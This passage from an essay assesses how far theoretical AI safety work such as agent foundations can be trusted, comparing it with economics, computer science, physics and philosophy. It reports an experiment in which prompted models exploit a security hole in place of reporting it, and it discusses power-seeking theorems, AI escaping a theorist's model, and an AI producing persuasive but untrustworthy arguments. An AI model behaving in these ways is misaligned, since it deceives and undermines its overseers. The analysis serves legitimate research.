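Xu and colleagues' second experiment is about deception. Each round, a model can exploit a security hole or report it. Reporting earns 10 points, while exploiting earns 100 or loses 100 if the model is caught. Exploiting therefore has the higher expected score only when the chance of being caught is below 45%. The theory implies that the agent's behaviour depends on the range of risks it is able to believe in. An agent that can't believe the risk is above 45% would keep exploiting however often it was caught, and one that can't believe the risk is below 45% would always report.

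Overconfident models exploited nearly every time, even when they were certain to be caught and lost 100 points a round, while pessimistic models almost never exploited, even when there was no risk. Xu and colleagues conclude that an agent's safety depends on its prior beliefs, and that developers should engineer those beliefs instead of rewards.

But they created the overconfident models with a prompt that told each one to estimate the risk at under 10%, adding that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The pessimistic prompt put the risk at over 90% and told the model that safety was its highest priority. So the experiment shows that these models follow their prompts for at least 50 rounds. Anyone who expected them to follow instructions would have predicted the same result without knowing any economics. And if an overconfident model had become cautious after being caught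 ten times in a row, the obvious explanation would have been that the prompt had failed to fix its beliefs, not that the theory was wrong.

A third group had instructions to estimate the risk from experience but to keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. These models exploited less as the risk rose, though many didn't stop completely when it passed 45%. For agents like these, the theory allows both exploiting and reporting to persist, so almost any rate of exploiting would have been consistent with it.

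The mathematics may still be useful because it describes exactly how an agent could keep making a mistake that its own experience seems to confirm. Some AI systems may well be in that position, but the experiments don't establish that these six are.

### Measuring the distance from the ideal

Measuring how far a system is from ideal makes it much harder to excuse a failed prediction by saying the system wasn't ideal enough. This distance can't be measured for AIXI, but Richens and colleagues included it in their theorem as δ. In a small environment, a researcher can find δ by calculating the best possible chance of achieving each goal and comparing it with the agent's record. The theorem then gives the minimum accuracy of the recovered model. Researchers can therefore check this assumption about the agent, unlike the assumption that it has perfectly consistent preferences or follows a particular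 prior.

Shai and colleagues could do something similar, because they knew the lowest prediction error any predictor could achieve on their sources. As training brought a network closer to that minimum, its activations matched the ideal beliefs more closely, both for Mess3 and for the source with two random digits. If the match had stopped improving or got worse as the networks approached the minimum, nobody could have explained the mismatch by saying that the networks were imperfect predictors.

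Wyeth's prediction could be tested this way too. A researcher could run a version of Solomonoff induction restricted to short programs with a time limit, and record its predictions on a set of unfamiliar sequences. The claim would then be that language models' predictions match these more closely than they match those of a simple repetition detector, and that better models' predictions match them more closely still. Setting the required level of agreement beforehand would keep anyone from settling for "reasonably good" afterwards.

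These measurements depend on knowing what the ideal would do. Researchers can calculate this for a 20-state environment or a three-symbol source, but not for English or a company's computer network. Shai and colleagues expect the calculation to become intractable as sources grow, and say the theory will need new testing methods. For now, the fairest tests of idealised models use artificial worlds much simpler than those in which people want to predict how AI systems will behave.

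## How do other fields justify models they cannot test directly?

Like agent foundations, other fields use models that they cannot test directly. Economists reason about cities that never existed, computer scientists about inputs no one will ever enter, physicists about energies no accelerator can reach, and philosophers about people who know all of logic. Researchers in each field have tried to explain why their models deserve belief, but their explanations rely on conditions that idealised agents don't always meet.

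### A city made of coins

In a 1978 book, the economist Thomas Schelling asked his readers to draw an eight-by-eight grid and scatter dimes and pennies over it, leaving some squares empty. A coin counts as content if at least a third of its neighbouring coins are of its own kind. The reader moves each discontented coin to the nearest empty square where it would be content, until no discontented coins remain.

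Under this rule, a mixed neighbourhood can quickly become segregated. A dime with two dimes and three pennies as neighbours stays, because two-fifths of its neighbours are dimes. If one of those dimes moves away, only a quarter of its neighbours are dimes, so the first dime leaves too. Suppose it lands next to a penny that had just enough pennies around it to stay, two out of six neighbours. Now only two of that penny's seven neighbours are pennies, so it has to move as well. The board tends to end up divided into blocks of dimes and blocks of pennies, even though a coin stays wherever at least a third of its neighbours are the same kind.

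Schelling moved coins around a grid to model how people choose where to live. He suggested that American cities might be racially segregated because people want to avoid being heavily outnumbered, not because they want to live apart. In *Credible Worlds*, Sugden (2000) asks how coins on a table could support a claim about real cities.

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by whether its assumptions are realistic. An expert billiards player doesn't calculate angles, for instance, but a theory that assumes he does may predict his shots very well. Sugden argues that this kind of view doesn't fit Schelling, who never states a testable prediction and works hard to make his assumptions believable. For example, Schelling describes a baseball camp where players happily sit at mixed tables but feel awkward about being the seventh at a table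 with six players of the other colour. This description would be pointless if only predictions mattered.

At the other extreme, the economic theorist Ariel Rubinstein compares models to fables. A fable leaves out most of life to make a point that may be worth remembering, but nobody uses a fable to make forecasts. Sugden, however, thinks we can learn something true about real cities from Schelling's model, and he has little patience with theorists who privately admit that they are playing a game.

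Sugden thinks a good model describes a credible world. Someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect it in Cleveland, because similar forces are probably at work there. Sugden proposes that we treat the city in Schelling's checkerboard model as one more case. It never existed but it could have, like the people in a realistic novel. The more credible it is, the more confidently we can extend what happens there to real places. For a model to be credible, its assumptions should fit each other and what we know about causes in the real world. A model whose people are highly rational in one situation and follow crude rules of thumb in another is like a novel in which somebody acts out of character.

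The philosopher Uskali Mäki sees Schelling's checkerboard model more as a laboratory experiment. It leaves out zoning, collective action and large income differences to isolate the effect of people's preferences. Sugden doubts that these omissions are enough to explain how the model relates to a real city, since it's hard to say what you would have to remove from Norwich to get a checkerboard.

Once the model has shown that mild preferences can cause segregation, there are three ways to apply it:

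| Kind of inference | What we observe in real cities | What we conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Mild preferences and segregation | The preferences cause the segregation |
| Prediction | Mild preferences | Segregation will occur |
| Abduction | Segregation | People have mild preferences |

Explanation and abduction both require us to have observed the effect. Nobody has observed the very powerful agents that Altair wants to understand, so only prediction is left, and it requires us to know that the cause is present. Psychologists can check this by asking people how they feel about their neighbours. But in the power-seeking theorems, the cause is a spread of goals that favours no outcome over another, and people disagree about whether training produces such a spread.

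AIXI also does badly on credibility because it has unlimited computing power while its environment has to be computable, the sort of mixture Sugden warns against. The robot in the hallway is more credible because someone could build a robot and three coloured rooms.

Judging credibility also depends partly on intuition, and Sugden offers only a few criteria. Even an experienced modeller's intuition can be wrong. Sugden tried Schelling's rules on a computer and reports that segregation develops whatever the threshold, as long as the coins have some preference about their neighbours. This claim seems too strong. Suppose a coin moves only if it has no neighbour of its own kind. With six randomly placed neighbours, this happens to one coin in 64, so hardly any coins would move and the board would stay mixed. Anyone can check this by running the model, which isn't possible for an intuition about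 a superintelligent agent.

Schelling's board also has a more modest use that doesn't depend on credibility. Schelling wrote that such an exercise can discredit claims that begin "It stands to reason that". The board shows that sharp segregation doesn't logically require strong prejudice or deliberate policy, and a single counterexample is enough to show this, however artificial. Sugden (2009), in *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms*, discusses the idea that such conceptual exploration eventually contributes to explanatory theories. Idealised agents can serve as counterexamples just as well as Schelling's coins. For example, Thornley's rule shows that someone can have incomplete preferences and still avoid a sure loss, even if the woman with the egg and the wedding album doesn't exist.

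### An algorithm that ought to be slow

In 2021 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi compared work on AI safety to curing a disease that hasn't appeared yet, so nobody can take samples or try out drugs. Scientists normally make a prediction and check it, and engineers try something, see how it fails and fix it. Shimi thinks both methods still help, but researchers can apply them only to systems that resemble the ones they worry about, which makes the results less reliable. He concludes that researchers should borrow ways of producing knowledge from any field and say which ones they are using. He borrows mostly from theoretical computer science, which grew out of work like Turing's analysis of computation.

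One of his examples starts from the simplex algorithm, which solves problems such as planning a factory's production for the highest profit when labour and materials are limited. If the profit and the limits are all linear, the possible plans form a solid with flat faces, and at least one of its corners is a best plan. The algorithm starts at a corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better one until no neighbouring corner is better. In practice this usually takes very little time. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems in which a standard version of the algorithm visits every corner of a distorted cube. In 50 dimensions the cube has 2⁵⁰ corners, which would take about 36 years to visit at a million per second.

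Computer scientists usually judge an algorithm by its worst case, because they rarely know which inputs people will give it. For simplex, the worst case was plainly a poor guide. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained why in the early 2000s with a method they called smoothed analysis. An opponent picks the worst input, chance then disturbs it slightly, and we calculate how long the algorithm takes on average:

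smoothed time = max(x) E[time on (x + noise)]

"Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms: Why the Simplex Algorithm Usually Takes Polynomial Time" (Spielman and Teng, 2004) proves that when small random noise is added to any linear programming problem, the expected running time of a version of simplex grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem and of 1 divided by the size of the noise. Real data contain small errors, so a real problem is very unlikely to be exactly one of those on which simplex is extremely slow.

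To illustrate what the method measures, suppose an algorithm has a million possible inputs, arranged in a row. It takes 100,000 steps on each slow input and 100 on each of the others. The noise moves the input at random to one of the 1,000 closest positions, including its own.

| Slow inputs | Average over all inputs | Worst case | Worst case after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just one | About 100 steps | 100,000 steps | About 200 steps |
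| 1,000, all next to each other | About 200 steps | 100,000 steps | 100,000 steps |

If there is one slow input, the noise nearly always moves the algorithm away from it. If there is a block of 1,000, the opponent picks the middle of the block and the noise makes no difference. So the result depends on where the slow inputs are as well as how many there are.

Shimi sees a similar pattern in the power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues. Goals that give an agent no reason to seek power are like the slow inputs, rare and easily lost through small changes, but developers want these goals. A developer who aims for one and misses slightly will probably end up with a goal that makes power useful. Shimi also uses the comparison to find ways the argument could fail. Developers might aim at the safe goals accurately, or choose from a smaller set of goals in which safe ones are common. Their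 mistakes might also be small, whereas the theorems cover every possible rearrangement of the rewards.

The possibility that mistakes are small weakens the comparison more than Shimi suggests. Counting every rearrangement is closer to averaging over all inputs than to adding a little noise. For example, the robot that gets 10 for being off and 3, 2 or 1 for the three rooms would still switch itself off if each reward were wrong by up to 1, because being off would be worth at least 9 and no room more than 4. Most complete shuffles of its rewards, however, would send it through the door. We can't tell from the theorems alone whether a training mistake is more like a small error or a complete shuffle.

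Spielman and Teng were also explaining a known fact. Programmers had been running the simplex algorithm since the 1940s and knew that it was fast. Nobody has a comparable record of how very powerful agents behave.

Shimi also borrows methods that depend less on data. Complexity theorists often prove that a problem is hard by showing that any solution to it would also solve another problem known to be hard. Shimi applies this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops tracking what people want once someone optimises it hard enough. For example, if you measured your exercise by how often you put on your running shoes, you could raise the count without exercising more. Some people object that human values keep changing, so there is no fixed target for the measure to miss. Shimi replies that a moving target looks at least as hard to hit as a fixed one, so any proof of difficulty for fixed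 values would also apply to changing ones. He grants that people dispute this, with some reason, because a moving target might be easier to hit if people's values can drift towards whatever an AI gives them.

He also compares Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that an agent's competence does not determine its goals, to theorems showing that certain methods of proof can't settle a famous open question in complexity theory about which problems computers can solve quickly. The thesis implies that showing an AI will be competent is not enough to show that it will share human values. That is a useful warning, but the theorems have proofs, while the thesis is an informal claim that Bostrom himself qualifies.

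*How theory can help AI safety* also uses complexity theory as a model for what agent foundations might achieve. A programmer sorting 10,000 items avoids a method that takes about n³ steps if another takes about n², because a trillion steps is so much more than 100 million that she doesn't need the exact figures. The essay expresses hope for similar results about AI, such as a proof that some outcome becomes exponentially unlikely. Simplex again shows the risk of relying on such results alone. A rule against algorithms with an exponential worst case would have excluded it, but programmers knew from running it that it was one of the most useful algorithms.

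### A theory without rivals

String theory proposes that the known particles are tiny vibrating strings. Its characteristic effects should appear only at energies many orders of magnitude beyond those of present experiments, yet some physicists trust it a good deal. One of their reasons is that nobody has found another theory that does the same job, despite decades of trying. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) argue in *The No Alternatives Argument* that failure to find an alternative can be a reason to believe a theory.

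A failed search for rivals suggests that few rivals exist, and the fewer there are, the more likely it is that physicists have already found the right theory. Suppose the probabilities are these:

| Possible rivals | Probability beforehand | Probability that the theory is true | Probability that nobody finds a rival | Probability after the search fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
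| Many | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.33 |

Before the search, the theory's probability is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30. After the search fails, it is about 0.67 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.1, or 0.37. (By "true", Dawid and colleagues mean only that the theory agrees with all past and future observations.)

They prove that a failed search always raises the theory's probability under fairly weak assumptions. Extra rivals must never make a failed search or the truth of the theory more likely, and must sometimes make both less likely. The search must also affect the theory's probability only through the number of rivals. The proof allows for infinitely many rivals, as long as nobody is certain that there are. It also assumes that the number of rivals is independent of how hard the problem is. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, points out this assumption and proves a more general theorem.

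The increase may be very small, since people may have failed to find a rival only because the problem is too hard for them. Suppose that easy and hard problems are equally likely. If there are few rivals, the probability that nobody finds one is 0.65 for an easy problem and 0.95 for a hard one. If there are many, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.75. These figures average to the 0.8 and 0.4 in the table. The failed search raises the probability that the problem is hard from 0.50 to about 0.71. For someone who already knew it was hard, the theory's probability rises only from 0.30 to 0.32. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty.

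Their suggested remedy is to look at the field's track record. If similar theories keep making successful predictions, there are probably few rivals in that area, or physicists would have picked the wrong one more often. If the record makes it 90% likely that rivals are few, the theory has a probability of 0.46 before the search for rivals and 0.48 after it. Nearly all the extra support comes from the record, which consists of ordinary tests of other theories. Physicists had such a record when they argued from the 1980s onwards that only a Higgs mechanism would fit their data, and in 2012 experimenters at CERN found a Higgs particle.

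Tushar Menon objects that the argument matters only if one chooses implausible initial probabilities. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that suitable probabilities are plausible in a successful research field. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, thinks the proof begs the question, because it can convince only people who already accept that this kind of evidence can support a theory.

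The physicist Carlo Rovelli objects to the word "confirmation" because Bayesians say a theory is confirmed by anything that raises its probability, even from 0.30 to 0.37, while most scientists mean that the evidence has made the theory reliable. He agrees that physicists use arguments like this one to decide what to work on, but he doesn't think that makes the resulting theories trustworthy. George Ellis and Joseph Silk, writing in *Nature* in 2014, accused Richard Dawid of changing the standard for accepting theories. They pointed out that experiments had refuted beautiful theories before, including the steady-state theory of the universe, and they wanted defenders of any theory to say what observation would make them give it up. These objections don't refute the theorem, which is about whether the probability rises, not how far, but Rovelli is right that a rise of 0.07 can't replace a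 test.

A critic replying to Altair compared agent foundations to string theory, complaining that both fields use what people can observe (humans and present-day AI in agent foundations, known particles in string theory) mainly as targets to fit their models to. Early computer scientists could at least expect to build computers one day. Altair answered that he wants to understand agency in general, not just idealised superintelligences.

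If anything, the comparison makes agent foundations look better supported than it is. String theorists have to recover quantum mechanics, gravity and the known particles together, which makes it hard to invent a rival, although others in the same discussion noted that string theory has a great many versions that experiments cannot yet tell apart. Theories of ideal agents have no comparable body of data to match, and the argument's basic premise is false for them because rivals are easy to find. There are three decision theories for Newcomb's problem alone, and several definitions of an agent.

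Logical induction has few known competitors, which may be evidence in its favour, but not many people have looked for one. If a group this small would fail to find a rival with probability, say, 0.95 when few rivals exist and 0.90 when many do, the failed search raises the model's probability only from 0.30 to 0.305.

It is also unclear how to count rivals to a norm. Dawid and colleagues treat two theories as one if they make the same predictions, but a norm makes no predictions. They think their argument could in principle support a philosophical theory, but nobody could say by how much, because philosophical theories have no record of empirical testing.

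### Norms and simplifications

Philosophers who study ideal belief have a problem much closer to that of agent foundations, because many of their models are norms too. In *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, Roussos (2021) argues that they have to treat their mathematics as either a theory or a model, and that the work makes much more sense as modelling. Philosophers who treat it as a theory must accept everything it implies, and the standard Bayesian account implies that mathematicians were irrational not to be certain of Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone had proved it. A model can contain useful falsehoods, like a physicist's frictionless plane.

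On this reading, an ideal agent can differ from real people for two reasons. Some differences come from norms, such as the rule that you shouldn't be less confident of a conclusion than of a claim you know implies it. Others come from simplifications, such as the assumption that the agent sees every implication, which keeps the mathematics manageable. Together, that norm and that simplification make the agent logically omniscient. Roussos would call this omniscience an artefact, a side effect of the model that people shouldn't try to live up to. He wants models to come with a key, as maps do, showing which features to take seriously.

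Colyvan (2013) argues that many so-called norms of rationality are simplifications, comparable to the assumption in fluid mechanics that liquids can't be compressed. If so, someone who defends such a norm has to show that it is a useful simplification, not that a rational person would obey it.

Titelbaum (2021), in *Normative Modeling*, asks whether we can model groups of normative truths the way scientists model parts of nature. As Roussos describes his account, a normative model is meant to fit normative facts, such as the fact that it is irrational to believe a contradiction. Roussos replies that modellers never have access to these facts, only to people's considered judgements, which can be mistaken just as measurements can. He also thinks a model is normative because of how it is used. An economist can use a set of equations to predict what shoppers will do, and a philosopher can use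 the same equations to say what they should do.

One of his examples shows how to detect an artefact. Majority voting can produce a circle, as it did on the company board. In 1983 William Gehrlein used simulations to show that circles become more likely as the number of voters grows. With three options and three voters, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) give a circle. With a huge electorate, the figure approaches 8.8%. Circles are also more likely when there are more options. His results worried people who thought that circles would make democracy irrational, but researchers who looked at real votes found few circles.

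Gehrlein had assumed that voters may hold any ranking, which is a democratic norm, and that all six rankings are equally likely, which is a simplification. Suppose instead that one ranking is slightly more popular, so that each voter has a 20% chance of ranking the options X, Y, Z and a 16% chance of each other ranking. Each voter then has a 52% chance of preferring X to Y, and the same chance of preferring Y to Z and X to Z. Among a million voters, about 520,000 will prefer X to Y, give or take about 500, and the other two votes will be just as clear, so it is practically impossible for the majority preferences to form a circle. Christian List proved in 2001 that even slight deviations from equal likelihood, if they are of a suitable kind, have this effect when there are enough voters.

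The power-seeking theorems also treat outcomes as interchangeable, so the same test applies to them. If the robot's reward for each room is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and its reward for being off is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.1, the probability that it should go through the door falls from 75% to about 68%. The result changes gradually rather than collapsing, so it isn't an artefact of the kind Gehrlein found, though a larger bias towards being off can still reverse it.

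Treating ideal agents as models also helps explain how someone could be rational without satisfying Completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. Roussos discusses a weaker requirement for beliefs, that someone may leave gaps as long as she could fill them in without contradicting herself. The woman with the egg and the wedding album would meet the same requirement for preferences, because she could make hers complete and consistent by deciding that she prefers the album even to the egg plus a dollar. Completeness would then be a simplification that she is free to ignore, so a theorem that assumes it would not be enough to establish what she ought to do.

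Agent foundations researchers can therefore adopt much of this method, but they have to be careful when moving from norms to predictions. Roussos criticises economists who defend transitive preferences as a norm and then use them to predict behaviour. Such predictions require people's preferences to be at least roughly transitive in fact. Using money-pump arguments to predict what AI will do raises the same problem, because a defence of a norm doesn't show that an AI will conform to it.

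Modellers can also dismiss any unwelcome result as an artefact of the model. The philosopher Rosanna Keefe avoids modelling in her work on vague language because she wants every implication of her account to be open to counterexamples. In decision theory, a follower of FDT could say that the theory isn't meant to cover Bomb, and a follower of CDT could say the same about Newcomb's problem. Roussos, in his review *Daniel Greco, Idealization in Epistemology*, agrees with Greco that not every model is acceptable and that people can still criticise one another's models. For such criticism to work in decision theory, each side would have to say which cases its theory covers before seeing how the theory handles them.

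## Is reasoning without experiments reliable enough?

Economists who use Schelling's checkerboard model can at least compare it with real cities. Critics of agent foundations think that researchers who have no real cases to compare their models with will mostly go wrong, even if their proofs are sound. Part of the dispute is whether intelligence has an exact theory.

### Momentum or fitness

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo compared intelligence with momentum and with evolutionary fitness. Momentum has a precise definition, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but biologists can't write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its traits, because fitness depends on almost everything about the organism and its surroundings.

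Ngo called the view that intelligence is more like momentum "realism about rationality". People who hold it find it natural to think that there is one ideal decision theory, or that contradictory preferences are bad even for someone who never loses anything by them. A friend of his said that accepting contradictory moral intuitions was like feeling that 51, which is 3 × 17, is prime and adopting that as an axiom. Ngo thought that moral intuitions were more like tastes in food. You might want your tastes to be consistent, but you would put up with some inconsistency if they were strong enough. His main reason for doubting realism was that human brains, animal brains and neural networks are all messy.

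Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning, replied that fitness is easy to define as an organism's expected number of descendants, and that biologists routinely study evolution with mathematical models. In her view, only the particular organisms are complicated. She wrote that a fairly simple theory of planets could explain what shapes continents can have, even though nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. She compares a human brain to Africa, and wants a theory of minds in general.

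Another commenter doubted that such a theory would be simple, because algorithms tend to get more complicated as they get better. The obvious way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. Faster methods take about n^2.8 or n^2.4, and each is much more complicated than the one before. The best ways of thinking might also be long and complicated. Kosoy answered that a theory could still define the problem and explain how good a solution can be for a given length and running time. That seems right, but such a theory might reveal little about how any particular system thinks.

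### Is there a perfect version?

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, surprised Ngo by agreeing that rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but he didn't think this mattered much. Fitness is messy, but biologists still have a theory of evolution that explains why animals resemble one another, and Demski wants a similar theory for agents.

Ngo then restated the disagreement in 2020 as being about how much we can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AI systems people are worried about. Einstein learned a great deal by imagining extreme speeds, but a biologist who imagined animals that lived for ever and had unlimited offspring might never have discovered evolution. Perfect rationality, like "perfect fitness", may not even make sense.

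Demski replied that agent foundations had inherited the idea of perfect rationality and was trying to take it apart. Logical induction, for example, describes how a reasoner with limited computing power improves. Ngo doubted that this approach would get far if the ideal it started from was incoherent. Demski could point out that Garrabrant and colleagues replaced a requirement no real reasoner could meet with one an algorithm can meet, while Ngo could point out that their guarantees still hold only in the limit.

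Rohin Shah thought the important question was whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough to build on. A programmer can write x + y in Python without thinking about the underlying machine code, and other programmers can build a search engine on that code. This works because each layer hardly ever fails. Suppose a conclusion depends on 20 layers and is right only if they all hold. If each layer independently holds 99% of the time, the conclusion is right about 82% of the time, but if each holds 90% of the time, it is right only about 12% of the time.

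Less precise theories are still useful for conclusions one step away from the theory. For example, evolutionary theory implies that overusing antibiotics will lead to resistant bacteria. Shah expected a theory of rationality to be this kind of theory, and he thought present-day machine learning was more than one step away from it.

Demski suggested another way to reach high confidence, borrowed from computer security. An engineer doesn't need an exact model of every attacker if her argument depends on only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. If three independent assumptions each have a 95% chance of being true, there is an 86% chance that all three are. Shah replied that the assumptions have to be about the system someone actually builds. The power-seeking theorems show why this matters. They need few assumptions, but one of them is that training treats outcomes as interchangeable.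 That is a claim about real systems, and nobody has grounds to give it a 95% chance of being true.

By 2025 Ngo more or less endorsed the view he had once criticised, as he wrote in the discussion under Altair's essay. He added that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

### Models that look alike

In the same discussion, a critic argued at length against Altair's claim that experiments have little bearing on his work. For every simplified model that predicts well, the critic said, there are a million similar-looking ones that don't, and only data can separate them. He added that mathematical rigour is no help until you know that the model fits the problem. He thought people and present-day AI systems resemble agents in some ways but not others, and he wanted agent foundations to find out which. He did not see how anyone could do that without new data.

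The history of astronomy is a good test of Ngo's argument. One of his readers imagined two groups of early astronomers. The first was sure that planets follow a simple rule and guessed that they move in circles, while the second thought nature was too complicated for simple rules. The circles were wrong, but the people who eventually found the answer worked in the first group's tradition. Ngo replied that planetary motion happens to suit mathematics, but that people studying what makes a new company succeed would learn more by trying things out than by writing elegant equations.

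The orbit of Mars also illustrates the critic's point. It is an ellipse only about 0.4% narrower than it is long. Johannes Kepler gave up on circles because his best circular model differed from Tycho Brahe's observations by up to 8 minutes of arc, about a quarter of the Moon's width in the sky. Faith in a simple rule kept Kepler searching, but since a circle is at least as elegant as an ellipse, he needed the measurements to find out which simple rule was true.

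The critic also thought that stories about the success of pure thought were misleading. When someone asked Einstein what he would have done if observations had contradicted general relativity, he said he would have felt sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. People remember this because he was right, and forget the equally confident theorists who were wrong. Most pure mathematics also never has any practical use.

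Another commenter replied that people forget failed experiments too, so forgotten failures are no reason to prefer experiments. The commenter listed ideas that began as thought, including Galileo's relativity, information theory, Turing's machines and Schrödinger's prediction that genes would be an irregular crystal. Counting successes also ignores how much each is worth. If one theory in 100 succeeds and is worth 1,000, while one experiment in 10 succeeds and is worth 10, then a theory is worth 10 on average and an experiment is worth 1.

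The critic answered that discarding ideas after failed experiments is how science is supposed to work. A theorist who never tests anything cannot find out that a theory should be discarded. He added that several of the listed ideas became reliable only after scientists tested them and corrected the early versions.

This last exchange weakens the argument from value, because the calculation assumes that people will recognise the one good theory in 100. If they can't, they may build on one of the other 99. People can sometimes recognise a good theory by analysis alone, as Gödel did with Turing's definition. But the critic had already suggested that computation may be a special case, unusually easy to make exact.

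A supporter of agent foundations can fairly argue that waiting for better data is also dangerous. In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022), Adam Shimi lists ordinary scientific assumptions that may fail for very powerful AI, such as the assumption that researchers can safely learn from their failures. Engineers on the Apollo programme did this constantly, because parts of their rockets kept breaking. If a powerful AI's first failure could be catastrophic, researchers have to do some of the work before there is anything to observe.

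But Shimi's list doesn't reassure theorists either. Scientists usually assume that they can study a thing apart from its surroundings. In computer security, someone can prove that no realistic calculation can break a code, but an attacker can still read the key from the processor's power use, which the proof left out. A powerful AI might likewise exploit whatever a theorist's model leaves out.

### Judging the field by its results

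In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, assessed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of agent foundations began, and tried to estimate how useful its research programme on "highly reliable agent designs" would be. The programme covered decision theory, uncertainty about mathematics, and trust in successors, and aimed at a complete and principled account of how an AI system should reason and decide. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes it as one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

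Dewey thought there was perhaps a 25% chance that the work would apply to early advanced AI. He had found no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms to predict, explain or fix a problem in a working AI system. He had found no such use even of AIXI, which had been around for years, though two accomplished researchers told him that they found it inspiring.

He also noticed how few AI researchers supported the programme. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own advisers to review five of the papers. Some reviewers found parts of the work impressive, but overall the group saw little potential for it to reduce the risks. This lowered his estimate to about 20%. He found other approaches more promising, especially training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, so he put the chance that the programme would make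 an important difference at about 10%.

He was more generous about decision theory. Few philosophers had taken up MIRI's ideas there, but he blamed this mostly on poor communication, because a handful of philosophers he trusted thought well of the work and he knew of no good objections. The lack of objections was weak evidence, since hardly anyone had looked for them. Schwarz published his objections the following year, and MacAskill published his in 2019.

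Nate Soares of MIRI replied that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used. He thought the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes gave a better picture of what basic theory can do. He may be right, but these are some of the most successful theories ever proposed, so they are the kind of sample, selected for success, that Altair's critic complained about.

Even at 10%, Dewey wanted someone to continue the work, since few others would do it if MIRI stopped. A reader commenting on *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quoted a similar argument from the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna. She thinks of safety research as a portfolio and considers MIRI's programme valuable because it relies on assumptions that no other group is exploring. This is a good reason to fund a small field, but it doesn't show that the field's conclusions are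 correct.

How successful the research has been also depends on its aim. Some supporters hoped for a precise theory from which engineers could build an agent they understood, but nobody has produced one yet. Others wanted only to become less confused, so that developers could more easily foresee and explain problems. Thornley's work on shutdown is a fair example of success by that standard, since it shows which premises a designer has to give up.

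Dewey said that a successful application to existing AI systems was most likely to change his mind. Since then, Shai and colleagues have predicted the geometry inside a transformer, and Cullen and colleagues have trained language models to have Thornley's unusual preferences. These results are better than anything Dewey could point to in 2017, but neither came from a complete account of ideal reasoning. Much of his remaining hope rested on the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from the machine learning of 2017. The leading systems of 2026 are still trained neural networks, so by his reasoning there is probably less hope now.

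In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would probably put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. The methods might still have worked with more time. Others have continued this kind of work elsewhere, including Kenton and Richens at Google DeepMind and Oesterheld and Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon University. This partly answers Dewey's worry that AI researchers weren't interested, though these researchers mostly ask narrower questions than MIRI did.

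### Who checks the claims?

Other researchers have to find the mistakes in a theoretical argument if experiments can't reveal them. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for signs of such checking in ten AI alignment papers. Nine discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to refute its main claim.

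Ten papers are too few to establish much. The 95% confidence interval for the share citing an independent check runs from 0% to 27.8%. If a quarter of all such papers had cited one, a random sample of ten would still include none about 6% of the time. Navaie also classified the papers alone, and he describes the result as a pilot for a larger study. A paper can cite only checks made before it appeared, so the measure would not count a replication published a year later.

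The papers in the sample were about training from human feedback, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, the inner workings of networks, and robustness. None were about agent foundations. We can't assume that theorists do better or worse, because their work needs a different kind of check. Anyone with the right training can verify a proof without a laboratory, and sometimes a computer can verify it.

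Theorists have caught some important errors. Orseau refuted Hutter's conjecture that AIXI would do well in the long run, and Thornley showed that many people had cited coherence theorems for a claim the theorems don't imply. But thirteen years passed between Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal and a published proof that every policy is. A referee who only checked Hutter's proof would not have noticed that the result doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

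Navaie proposes that researchers commission at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim, and that the field reward people who find flaws. In agent foundations, this could mean paying someone to look for an object that meets a new definition but clearly shouldn't, like Filan's bottle cap. A good counterexample takes far less time to check than to find. But failing to find one would be weak evidence for the definition unless the searchers were skilled and had tried hard.

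### When AI does the thinking

Some researchers hope that AI will soon do much of this work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that whether this can be done safely depends on how well people can evaluate the results. He distinguishes work that improves a number, such as a benchmark score, from normal science, which people judge by experiments or by formal methods like those of mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, people have neither when they need to judge the work, so they can only think and argue about it. Einstein's relativity doesn't count, because people could check it with mathematics and observations.

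Carlsmith gives logical induction and Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as examples of conceptual research, but he also counts mathematics as normal science, so each of these works includes both kinds of research. People can easily evaluate an AI's proof that no efficient trader can exploit a market, but it is harder to evaluate the AI's claim that such a market is a good model of reasoning. Philosophers' long disagreements suggest that people judge such claims poorly.

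People also have less evidence about an AI's motives than about a colleague's. Carlsmith compares this to a detective judging a suspect's alibi. A detailed, consistent alibi is good evidence only if the suspect couldn't have invented it. Likewise, a persuasive argument from an AI is weaker evidence if training has taught it to produce whatever its judges find persuasive.

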